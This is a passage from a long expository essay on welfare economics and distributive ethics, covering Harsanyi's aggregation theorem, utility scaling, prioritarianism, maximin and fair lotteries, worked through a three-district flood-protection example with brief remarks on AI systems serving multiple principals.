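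*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) applies the theorem to a designer who cares about several measures of accuracy and several of fairness, with these measures taking the place of individual people. Under a condition like Pareto indifference, the designer's overall objective has to be a weighted sum of the measures. A weighted sum trades one measure for another at a constant rate, so it cannot include a floor, such as a minimum level of fairness that must be met however much accuracy would improve without it. The paper also notes that the result can fail under a weaker Pareto condition, which constrains the designer only when one option is strictly better on every measure. Somebody who wants a floor can therefore reject the stronger condition without being inconsistent.

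### Putting utilities on a common scale

The proof does not establish how a unit of one household's utility compares with a unit of another's. If an analyst multiplies the utility of every household in C by ten and divides its weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same, so a weight of 2 has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. Mongin and Pivato point out that the impartial observer's equal weights have the same problem.

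One way to fix the scales is to assume that analysts can compare levels of well-being between people, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Take two levels, v and w. A world with the household from A at w and the household from C at v must be as good as a world with them the other way round:

U_A(w) + U_C(v) = U_A(v) + U_C(w)

Rearranging this shows that moving from w to v adds the same utility for either household. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone then has the same utility function, apart from constants that cancel out of any comparison. The logarithmic calculation for the three districts relies on this principle and also assumes that households with equal consumption are equally well off, which is false if one of them spends a third of its money on medical care.

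A second method, called relative utilitarianism, scales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the utilities with equal weights. Mongin and Pivato list several economists who derived this rule from different sets of axioms. It doesn't require comparing one person's life with another's, but the analyst has to decide which outcomes count as the best and worst, and that decision can determine the result. In the table below, every household has the same logarithmic attitude to gambles, and only the scale changes between rows.

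| Scale for each household's utility | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln c for everyone | 7.5 | 9.2 | 10.0 | C |
| ln c times the household's own present consumption | 900,000 | 550,000 | 300,000 | A |
| 0 without its district's scheme, 1 with it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| 0 at its lowest foreseeable consumption, 1 at its highest | 5.4 | 6.6 | 3.6 | B |

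The last row applies if households in A and B could end up with anything from half to double their present consumption, and households in C, whose lives are less secure, with anything from a quarter to four times theirs. A given gain is a smaller share of C's wider range, so the rule penalises C's residents for their insecurity. The second row gives the same totals as ordinary benefit-cost analysis, so the unweighted sum is compatible with the aggregation theorem. Rejecting that sum requires a further premise, such as the one about swapping levels of well-being.

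Scales matter even more if an agency asks people how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In this model, people can get a result they like better by multiplying all their reported utilities by a number above one. A larger number always helps more, so no best report exists. Forcing everyone's report into a range from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but people could still lie about outcomes between their best and worst.

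In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a natural unit of well-being, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, with this unit, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in income. An agency could hardly test the sensitivity of 3,000 households. A single function of consumption is cruder, but residents can read and dispute it.

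Some economists deny that anyone can compare different people's utilities. Harsanyi replied that a planner whose choices satisfy the conditions acts as if it had made these comparisons, even when it lacks the facts to make them well. The same is true of a program that ranks schemes by a fixed formula.

### Do gambles measure well-being?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the numbers in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, while utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go. The two can differ. Suppose that well-being rises with the square root of consumption, but that households are cautious and gamble as if their utility were logarithmic. Adding up well-being gives equity weights of about 0.71, 1 and 1.41, and totals of $636,000, $550,000 and $424,000, so A ranks first. Adding up the utilities from gambles gives the earlier result, in which C ranks first.

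John Weymark made a related point in 1991. The axioms determine only how a person ranks gambles, and any function that preserves the ranking represents it equally well. If U is positive, an analyst could use U³ instead. The formula for the average would then no longer hold, and society's value would no longer be the sum of individual values. On this view, society's value is a sum only because the analyst chose a convenient way to represent preferences.

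Harsanyi thought the objection made no difference to policy. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he called Sen's position an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which the planner would maximise a sum of gamble utilities while refusing to call them welfare. He is right about the ranking, since a planner who accepts the three conditions and treats equally well-off households alike has to choose C in the square-root example, whatever any measure of happiness shows. But the planner would then be giving extra weight to gains in well-being at lower levels, which is prioritarian, not utilitarian. A utilitarian who trusted the square-root measure would choose A and reject one of the conditions.

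According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem establishes a link between risk and inequality without any further premise. If people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, society should be neutral about how well-being is divided, and if they should be cautious, society should favour the worse off to a matching degree. An agency that uses one curve to value households' risks and a different one to set equity weights therefore breaks either one of the theorem's conditions or the rule of treating equally well-off households alike.

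The philosopher John Broome defends the utilitarian reading with Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Equal increases in utility then represent equal increases in well-being. The hypothesis is hard to believe if well-being is measured independently, because it implies that a decent life for certain is no better than an even chance of a life twice as good or one worth nothing. But Broome doubts that people have a clear idea of how much better one life is than another before they think about gambles. If they don't, the hypothesis can serve as a definition of how much better one life is than another.

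Greaves develops this reply with an example about cubic packages. We can tell which of two packages is bigger, but we can't say whether it is "twice as big" until we decide whether size means length, area or volume. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite when the early utilitarians used it, so Harsanyi was making a vague term precise, not confusing two quantities. Greaves concedes that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, in which some people's well-being may count for more than others'.

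The strength of this defence depends on whether there are other good measures, and health economists have several. In the time trade-off, a state of health is worth half as much as good health if two years in it are as good as one healthy year. But this assumes that well-being adds up over a life, with no diminishing returns to longevity. The person trade-off compares benefits by finding how many people with a small benefit would balance one person with a large benefit, so it assumes that benefits add up across people. Since each alternative needs its own assumption, gambles are a reasonable choice of measure, though not the only one.

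Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start instead with an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without violating Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the well-being numbers must then agree with the gamble utilities, and that every other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of the same numbers. In the square-root example no such extension exists, so the proof gives a condition under which Harsanyi and the older utilitarians agree but doesn't show that the condition holds.

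Sen's objection can apply to an AI system without its designers noticing. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the aggregation theorem as a reason to train language models towards the average utility of their users. But its utilities come from preferences over sure outcomes, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem concerns gambles. A person's choices between sure outcomes show which answer they prefer, but not what risk they would take to get it. The theorem gives no reason to add up these utilities unless they also predict how people choose between gambles.

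### When people disagree about the risk

Everything so far assumes that people agree on the probabilities, but residents of a flood plain often don't. Leonard Savage's expected utility theory (1954) allows for such disagreement because it derives each person's probabilities, as well as their utilities, from their choices. But in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, a different paper from their argument about taxes, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) found that groups can't generally follow Savage's theory. They required a group to form its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from its members' values alone, to respect unanimous beliefs, and never to choose an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none. The only procedures that meet these requirements adopt one member's beliefs.

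Philippe Mongin proved a version in 1995 that is closer to the aggregation theorem. Suppose two people and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, society follows the Pareto principle and the two people agree on at least one choice. If their utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. Mongin and Pivato explain why with two possible states, such as a wet year and a dry year. Society's value for a plan has two terms, one for each state. The weighted sum of two people's values has four, one for each person in each state:

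a₁[p₁(wet)V₁(wet) + p₁(dry)V₁(dry)] + a₂[p₂(wet)V₂(wet) + p₂(dry)V₂(dry)]

Here p₁ and V₁ are the first person's probabilities and utilities, and p₂ and V₂ are the second's. The four terms reduce to two for every possible plan only if the two people have the same probabilities, they have the same utilities, or society ignores one person. Weaker theories of rational choice don't help much, because the conflict remains even if they require only that society prefer a plan whose result is better in every state.

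The problem arises when people agree for contradictory reasons, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate it with two gentlemen who plan a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying. If each is 85 per cent sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But one of them will die, so whatever the odds, fighting gives a total utility of −4, compared with 0 for calling off the duel.

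Agreement of this kind can also lead to a good choice. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a plan gives one person 20 and takes 10 from another, and which of them gains depends on which of two states occurs. Each person gives a probability of 0.6 to the state that favours them, so both expect to gain 8. Their reasons conflict, but the total gain is 10 in either state, so a planner would approve the plan whatever their forecast.

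Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. Averaging can discard information, however. Mongin and Pivato imagine three states with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One person learns that the third state is impossible, and another learns that the first is. Together they know that the second state is the true one, but each alone gives it a probability of only about 0.04, so the average is also about 0.04.

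In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) finds that a group can satisfy expected utility theory and also update correctly on new evidence if it adds up values but combines beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. This gives the right answer in the example with three states, because a zero from either person eliminates a state. But for the same reason, one person who wrongly rules out a flood can make the whole group ignore it.

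A flood agency that uses one forecast for everybody avoids the impossibility. It can add up utilities consistently, but it can no longer claim that it always follows people's unanimous preferences. If residents of C believe that floods come once in 300 years and the forecast is once in 100, they will value their scheme at about $100 a year per household while the agency values it at $300. Mongin and Pivato describe the usual defence, which is that people are the authority on what they want but can be wrong about facts. This defence depends on the forecast being accurate. Where residents know something that the model omits, such as a culvert that blocks every winter, the agency learns more by asking them for evidence than by averaging opinions about the risk.

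### AI systems that serve people with different beliefs

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask how an AI system should act for several principals (the people or organisations it serves) whose beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, and neither cares about the colour. If they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing it equally.

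A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed, equal weights will always share it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with any other fixed weights also leaves Alice or Bob with a lower expected utility than the bet does. To get the best deal by both principals' beliefs, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot later observed. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice everything scores 27 and sharing scores 20. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent with such shifting weights and studied it in a small test environment.

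The rule makes sense for companies or states that can refuse to join a project, since each must expect to gain before it will sign. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The rule is much less attractive for a public agency, because the bet on the cake is another case of spurious unanimity. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing produces 40. A flood agency that followed the rule would respond to a run of dry years by moving money towards the district whose residents had expected dry weather.

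## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Under the utilitarian rule, district C beats district B only because a dollar buys more well-being in a poorer household. The rule counts each unit of well-being equally, no matter who receives it. Many philosophers think an improvement to a life counts for more if that life is going badly, so an agency should sometimes accept a smaller total of well-being to help people who have little of it.

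### Two reasons a poor person's dollar may count for more

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this view well known. His 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses a choice that Thomas Nagel imagined. A parent with one healthy child and one disabled child can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child has a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child has 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb gives the higher total, 34 instead of 30, but Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent.

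Parfit's explanation is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers now call it prioritarianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives it a formula:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always rises, so more well-being is always better. It also gets flatter as it rises, so one more unit of well-being adds more to the score when it goes to someone with less. If g were a straight line, the rule would be utilitarian.

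The formula doesn't specify how much priority to give the worse off. In Nagel's case, the suburb still scores higher if g is the square root or the logarithm, two common choices, but the city scores higher if g(u) is −1/u (−0.150 against −0.151). Parfit thinks people have to use their judgement about how much priority to give, while Manski would have economists find out what the public actually prefers.

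Applied to money, the prioritarian rule gives an equity weight with two parts:

wᵢ = g′(uᵢ) × MUᵢ

MUᵢ is person i's marginal utility, and g′(uᵢ) is the slope of g, which measures how much an extra unit of that person's well-being matters. An extra dollar for a poor person may count for more because it adds more well-being, which utilitarians accept, or because that well-being matters more, which only prioritarians say. In Parfit's phrase, well-being has "diminishing marginal moral importance". *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, by Acland and Greenberg, separates "utility-weights", which correct for the bias in willingness to pay, from weights for equity.

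Marginal utility is an empirical matter, and Parfit notes that resources sometimes do more good for people who are already better off. A severely ill person, for example, might benefit less from a grant than a healthy one. A utilitarian would then favour the healthy person, whereas the prioritarian factor would still give more weight to the ill person's benefit. When an agency measures benefits directly in well-being, such as years of healthy life, the marginal utility of money drops out of the calculation. A utilitarian then counts every unit equally, but a prioritarian still gives more weight to units that go to the worse off.

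The final weight does not show which reason produced it. With logarithmic utility, a dollar in C has twice the weight of a dollar in B because of marginal utility alone. If well-being instead rises with the square root of consumption, marginal utility contributes a factor of 1.41 and setting g(u) = ln u contributes another 1.41, for the same total of 2. Broome has questioned on similar grounds whether prioritarianism is a separate theory, since anyone could rename g(u) "well-being" and add it up. The Encyclopedia replies that a measure of well-being should be plausible on its own, not designed to match a moral ranking. That requires an independent measure, and Hammitt, in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, finds no objective method for comparing people's utilities. An agency should therefore state the two factors separately, so that people who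 disagree with the weight can see which one they dispute.

### Priority without equality

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the lower the recipient's level of well-being, whether or not anybody else is better off, so they do not have to care about equality. Parfit compares the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

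Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. It seems to follow that if the sighted lost their eyes, the world would be better in one way, even though this did nothing for the blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Software can have this problem too. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) lists several measures of inequality that a planner can minimise, including the gap between the highest and lowest values divided by the average. For yearly consumption in the three districts, this measure is about 1.29. If a disaster halved consumption in A and helped nobody, it would fall to 0.6, so a system with this measure as its only objective would score the disaster as a large improvement.

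Most egalitarians also value total well-being, and moderate ones believe that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit objects that they must still find something good in levelling down. Larry Temkin accepts this. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he would not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters. Parfit concedes in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that his objection is not decisive, though he thinks it has considerable force.

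The prioritarian rule avoids the objection because any loss of well-being lowers the score and no part of the formula counts the loss as an improvement. However, the two views can lead to identical decisions. The Encyclopedia describes a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. The objection therefore applies to the reason for ranking outcomes a certain way, and an auditor who reads an agency's objective function may not be able to tell whether its designers cared about equality or about the badly off.

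Philosophers disagree about whether prioritarianism or egalitarianism explains more. Michael Otsuka has described a case with two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. He argues that prioritarians can explain a common intuition about their welfare and egalitarians can't, because nobody can compare two people who never both exist. Harvard University's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (2026) describes an article in which David O'Brien defends egalitarianism against this argument.

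### Transfers from better to worse off

Suppose one person has a well-being of 10 and another has 2, and a policy moves 3 units from the first to the second, leaving them at 7 and 5. The total has not changed, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Under the Pigou–Dalton condition, such a transfer is an improvement if it narrows the gap between the two people and affects no one else. Adler traces the idea to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, and notes that prioritarians apply it to well-being.

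Chen and Hooker use a weaker version of the Pigou–Dalton condition, which requires only that a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one not lower the score. A plain sum of well-being meets this version, so a system can satisfy it and still give the worse off no priority.

Adler defends the stronger version by comparing people's claims. Suppose Iris is better off than Juan, and a transfer would take from Iris exactly what it gives to Juan. Each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them. The amounts at stake are equal, so Juan's claim is stronger if how well off people are affects the strength of their claims at all. A utilitarian can answer that only the amounts matter. That principle leads directly to the utilitarian rule, so Adler's argument will mainly persuade people who already doubt the rule.

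Some rules that satisfy the transfer condition are not prioritarian. One multiplies the lowest well-being by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds them up. In the Encyclopedia's example, a policy raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90. A third person, Rick, lives far away and the policy doesn't affect him. If Rick's well-being is 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If it is 10, the policy lowers the score from 230 to 228. Prioritarians think Rick's situation should be irrelevant, a condition they call separability. Separability is also convenient, since a flood agency can compare two districts without collecting data on every other district in the country.

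Temkin argues against separability with a story about space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if the planet's people are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even if those people have the same level of wellbeing in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that in the better-off case, the travellers have reason to regret that they can't send the asteroid to people who need it more. This reply seems sufficient for an agency with a fixed budget, because its list of schemes will include some for people who need the money more.

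The last condition, continuity, excludes rules under which a tiny change in well-being reverses a clear ranking. Prioritarian sums are the only rules that satisfy continuity, separability and the transfer condition while also counting everyone impartially and treating any gain that harms nobody as an improvement. Adler built a general approach to policy on this foundation. *Matthew D. Adler*, Voorhoeve's review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, summarises the book's core proposal as choosing large public policies to maximise the expected value of such a sum.

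### The Atkinson formula and its zero point

The usual choice of g takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln u if γ = 1

A γ of zero gives the utilitarian rule, and a larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. Engineers call the same formula "alpha fairness", and Chen and Hooker find it unclear how to interpret the parameter in practice. One way to interpret it is to compare two people, one with half the well-being of the other. An extra unit of well-being counts twice as much for the worse-off person if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2. Anyone who agrees with Nagel about moving to the city needs a γ of about 1.9 or more.

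This interpretation relies on the phrase "half the well-being", which requires a non-arbitrary zero. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten. Adler and Treich (2015) point out in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that the Atkinson formula needs a ratio scale, which Nebel describes as one on which it is meaningful to say that one person is twice as well off as another.

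For the three districts, let u = ln(c/$10,000), where c is yearly consumption, so a household that consumes $10,000 a year has a well-being of zero. Let g(u) = ln u. The slope of g is then 1/u, and each household's weight is 1/u times 1/c.

| District | Well-being | Marginal utility relative to B | Priority relative to B | Equity weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 | $324,000 |
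| B | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $550,000 |
| C | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 3.26 | $979,000 |

C wins by much more than under the utilitarian rule. It stays ahead of B as long as its scheme avoids at least about $169 of damage per household, down from $275 under that rule.

Moving the zero point leaves the utilitarian totals unchanged, but the prioritarian totals depend on it:

| Consumption with zero well-being | Weight in A | Weight in C | Weighted total for C | Avoided damage per household at which C ties with B |
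|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.47 | 2.13 | $640,000 | $258 |
| $1,000 | 0.43 | 2.41 | $722,000 | $228 |
| $10,000 | 0.36 | 3.26 | $979,000 | $169 |
| $20,000 | 0.31 | 5.42 | $1,626,000 | $101 |
| $25,000 | 0.28 | 9.60 | $2,881,000 | $57 |

C ranks first in every row, so the zero point doesn't change this decision. But it would change many others, because a dollar in C counts about 4.5 times as much as a dollar in A in the first row and 34 times as much in the last. With a zero point of $20,000, C's weight already exceeds the maximum of 5 that Equitable Growth recommends.

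The formula also fails for the poorest people. With a zero point of $10,000, a household living on $10,500 has a weight of about 210, and for a household at $10,000 or below, ln u is undefined. An agency that uses the formula has to set the zero point below the consumption of anyone it serves, or cap the weights. Bare subsistence is a sensible starting point for the zero point, but the agency should publish the ranking for several zero points, because people can reasonably disagree about what subsistence costs.

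### Maximin, thresholds and products

As γ increases, the Atkinson formula approaches maximin, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person. Maximin is attractive because small gains to many well-off people can never justify ruining somebody. Prioritarian sums allow such trade-offs. With the functions in the example, a gain of $12 a year for each of about 61,000 households in A would outweigh one household in C losing $19,000 of its $30,000.

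Under maximin, only the worst off matter. If no scheme for C were feasible, maximin would rank a scheme for A, a scheme for B and doing nothing as equally good. Its extension, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing how the next worst off fare, and so on upwards, so it would rank the scheme for B highest. But leximin still gives absolute priority to the person at the bottom. In an example from the Encyclopedia, Darsh and a large group of people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else in the group of the illness. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh however large the group is, which few people would accept.

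Threshold, or sufficientarian, rules give priority only to people who don't have enough. One version first compares outcomes by a prioritarian sum that counts each person's well-being only up to a threshold. If two outcomes tie, it compares the unweighted total of well-being above the threshold. This fits the common reaction that a transfer from a billionaire to a millionaire doesn't seem like moral progress, although the Pigou–Dalton condition treats it as an improvement if the billionaire is better off than the millionaire.

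The difficulty is that the result depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold in the three-district example is the well-being of a household living on $25,000, everyone is above it and the rule gives the utilitarian answer, with C narrowly ahead. If it is $40,000, only C is below it, and C would win even if it saved only one dollar per household, however much A and B stood to gain. If it is $100,000, both B and C have priority, and A's $900,000 matters only in a tie. A small error in measuring income could also move a household from absolute priority to none.

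Some rules use a threshold to combine maximin with total well-being. Chen and Hooker describe one that follows maximin until doing so would reduce total well-being too much, then switches some people to the utilitarian rule. This rule is less extreme than leximin, but it can fail even the weak version of the transfer condition.

Another option is to multiply everyone's well-being together. This gives the same ranking as adding logarithms, so the example with g(u) = ln u was a product rule. Economists associate it with John Nash's theory of bargaining. Its main advantage is that people's utilities don't need a common unit. If the analyst doubles one person's numbers, every option's product doubles and the ranking stays the same. If two towns share a reservoir, one could measure its benefits in tonnes of wheat and the other in nights that tourists stay, and the result would not depend on the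 units.

The rule still needs a zero point for each person, and anyone at zero makes the whole product zero. In Nash's theory, zero is what each party would have without an agreement. If zero for the three districts meant having no scheme, each option would benefit one district and leave the other two at zero. All three products would then be zero, and the rule could not choose between the options.

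### One person with two possible futures

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that prioritarians give the wrong advice when a choice affects only one person. In the Encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before anyone knows which. The table shows Anandi's well-being in each case and the prioritarian score if g is the square root.

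| Treatment | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Average well-being | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected well-being, so it seems the prudent choice. A prioritarian who applies g to each possible result would choose the other treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask what could justify that choice when nobody else has a claim.

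Otsuka and Voorhoeve compare Anandi's case with a choice between two people. Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. A treatment could raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that it is sometimes right to help the worse-off person, even though the benefit is smaller, because the two people have competing claims. But prioritarians use the same calculation for this choice as for Anandi's. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians overlook the difference between trading one person's gains against another's and trading gains between possible futures of the same person.

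Parfit replied in 2012 with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at well-being level 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse-off one. We can raise the worse-off person from 10 to 20 or the better-off person from 80 to 91. The larger benefit gives each of them an expected well-being of 50.5, compared with 50 for the smaller one, yet Otsuka agrees that we should help the worse-off person. If Ted is removed from the case, Tom's chances and possible benefits stay the same, so Parfit asks why Tom could complain about missing the smaller benefit when Ted is there but not when Tom is alone.

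Otsuka can answer that, when Tom and Ted are both present, helping Tom, who is worse off, is certain to benefit someone who is badly off. Parfit responds that if a guaranteed effect is a good reason to act, a 50 per cent chance of the same effect is also a reason, just as we should prefer an even chance of saving ten lives to an even chance of saving five. His response assumes that the reason for helping Tom is his low level of well-being. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the reason is partly how Tom compares with Ted, so Parfit's response will not persuade them.

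Other prioritarians use g only to settle conflicts between people, and judge Anandi's treatment by expected well-being. Some accept the original conclusion and argue that a given benefit to a child matters more in a future where the child's life goes badly, even if no other child is affected. Another approach is to average each person's well-being over the possible results before applying g. This favours the treatment for the slight impairment, but it has other problems when many people share a risk. The objection also depends on Bernoulli's hypothesis, that the best option for Anandi is the one with the highest expected well-being. If prudence instead required Anandi to give worse outcomes the same extra weight that g gives them, the treatment for the severe impairment would be best for Anandi too.

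For a public agency, using g only when people's interests conflict seems most practical. A housing system could choose between two equally expensive services for one family based on that family's expected well-being, and use g to decide which families get a place. The choice between the three districts would still use g, because the budget covers only one scheme and the districts' interests therefore conflict.

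### Need, desert, queues and lotteries

Many institutions that give out scarce places don't maximise any of these sums. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) recommends that designers of AI systems study the rules these institutions have developed. Das draws on Jon Elster's work on "local justice", which examines how organ programmes, draft boards and similar bodies decide who gets a good or bears a burden.

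Three of the rules depend on how well off people are. Besides greatest need and greatest gain, an institution can go by best outcome and choose the person who would have the highest well-being with the resource. Suppose three families apply for one place:

| Family | Well-being without the place | Well-being with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| R | 8 | 10 | 2 |

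Pupil P has the greatest need, Q would gain the most and R would have the best outcome. A prioritarian would choose Q if g is the square root and P if g is the logarithm. No prioritarian would choose R, because R would gain only as much as P and starts from a higher level. Selective schools nevertheless often admit pupils like R, who will do best afterwards even if the school adds little.

Other rules, such as waiting time, lotteries and quotas based on status, don't require an estimate of well-being. Judgements about what people deserve don't either, but they can be dangerous. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis, a scarce treatment for kidney failure. It relied heavily on "social worth", which its members tended to judge by economic status.

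Some departures from a sum are justified. Transplant programmes commonly give priority to the sickest patients, even though overall results might be better if less sick patients received organs earlier. Das explains that people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. A sum that covers only the patients on the list leaves out this effect on everyone else. Unreliable measurement is another reason to depart from a sum. Das notes that predictions of human behaviour are often poor and that people have misreported their circumstances to get higher scores for homelessness services. An application date, which a queue relies on, is harder to fake. With a queue or a lottery, the agency also doesn't have to claim to know which of two families needs the place more when their scores differ by less than the likely error.

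But institutions that follow such rules separately can harm the same people repeatedly. Das warns that a series of locally just decisions may create a larger problem for a particular group. If the housing office, the school and the clinic all prioritize people by time on a local waiting list, a family that has to move after every flood can lose its place in all three.

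## Choosing between fair chances and fair outcomes when results are uncertain

Lotteries for scarce places raise a problem for any rule that scores only results. Suppose two families have equal claims to one home, and each would have a well-being of 64 with it and 16 without it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the home to the first family outright. But total well-being is 80 whichever family gets the home, so the coin doesn't change the expected total, and a utilitarian is indifferent. Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to attack Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. He thought the coin was better because it gives the second family a "fair shake".

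An ex ante judgement concerns people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, and an ex post judgement concerns their results afterwards. The coin gives the families equal prospects, since each expects a well-being of 40, but one still ends up with 64 and the other with 16. A prioritarian who applies the square root to prospects scores the coin at √40 + √40 ≈ 12.65 and naming a family at √64 + √16 = 12. A prioritarian who applies it to results gets 12 either way and, like the utilitarian, sees no advantage in the coin.

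### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi replied that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else, and that these include expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato report Sen's answer that this begs the question, since Diamond's case tests whether those standards suit a planner. Harsanyi also thought an official lottery unnecessary, because people's talents, health and life histories already come from "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

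Epstein and Segal (*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, 1992) side with Diamond. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals but replace expected utility theory for society with weaker conditions. One is that if society is indifferent between two options and people disagree about which is better for them, society prefers a coin flip between the options to either one. They prove that society must then rank options by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version takes the average expected utility and subtracts a penalty for variance between people.

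Epstein and Segal accept that the natural lottery is sometimes enough. Suppose surgeons could transplant organs without risk or cost. A utilitarian would be indifferent to a policy of making randomly chosen healthy people swap organs with the sick. On Epstein and Segal's theory, this second lottery makes things worse if everyone once had the same chance of good health. But equal chances at birth are hard to verify, and in *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues for an artificial lottery where the natural one may be biased. For instance, a family's place in a housing queue may depend on who told them about the scheme.

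Critics also ask why the tossing should ever stop, since once the first family has won, a second toss looks fairer than handing over the keys. Epstein and Segal answer that the families have already had equal chances, so they no longer have equal claims. The planner's later judgements therefore have to take past chances into account, which a program can't do if it keeps no record of earlier draws.

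Broome replies by including the fairness of the draw in the description of the results. On this view, losing a fair draw is a different result from never having had a chance. If never having had a chance lowers the second family's well-being by one unit, naming the first family gives a total of 79, and expected utility theory then favours the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the results and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. An analyst who is free to add such terms could also make almost any choice look consistent. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which chances are goods in their own right, so that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney.

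### When both people want the gamble

Timing affects more than fairness between two families. Suppose a reservoir operator has two plans for the coming season. The cautious plan gives each of two farmers a well-being of 38 for certain, while the bold plan gives each an even chance of 64 or 16.

| Way of judging | Cautious plan | Bold plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: expected well-being per farmer | 38 | 40 | Bold |
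| Prioritarian, ex ante: square root of expected well-being | 6.16 | 6.32 | Bold |
| Prioritarian, ex post: expected square root of well-being | 6.16 | 6 | Cautious |

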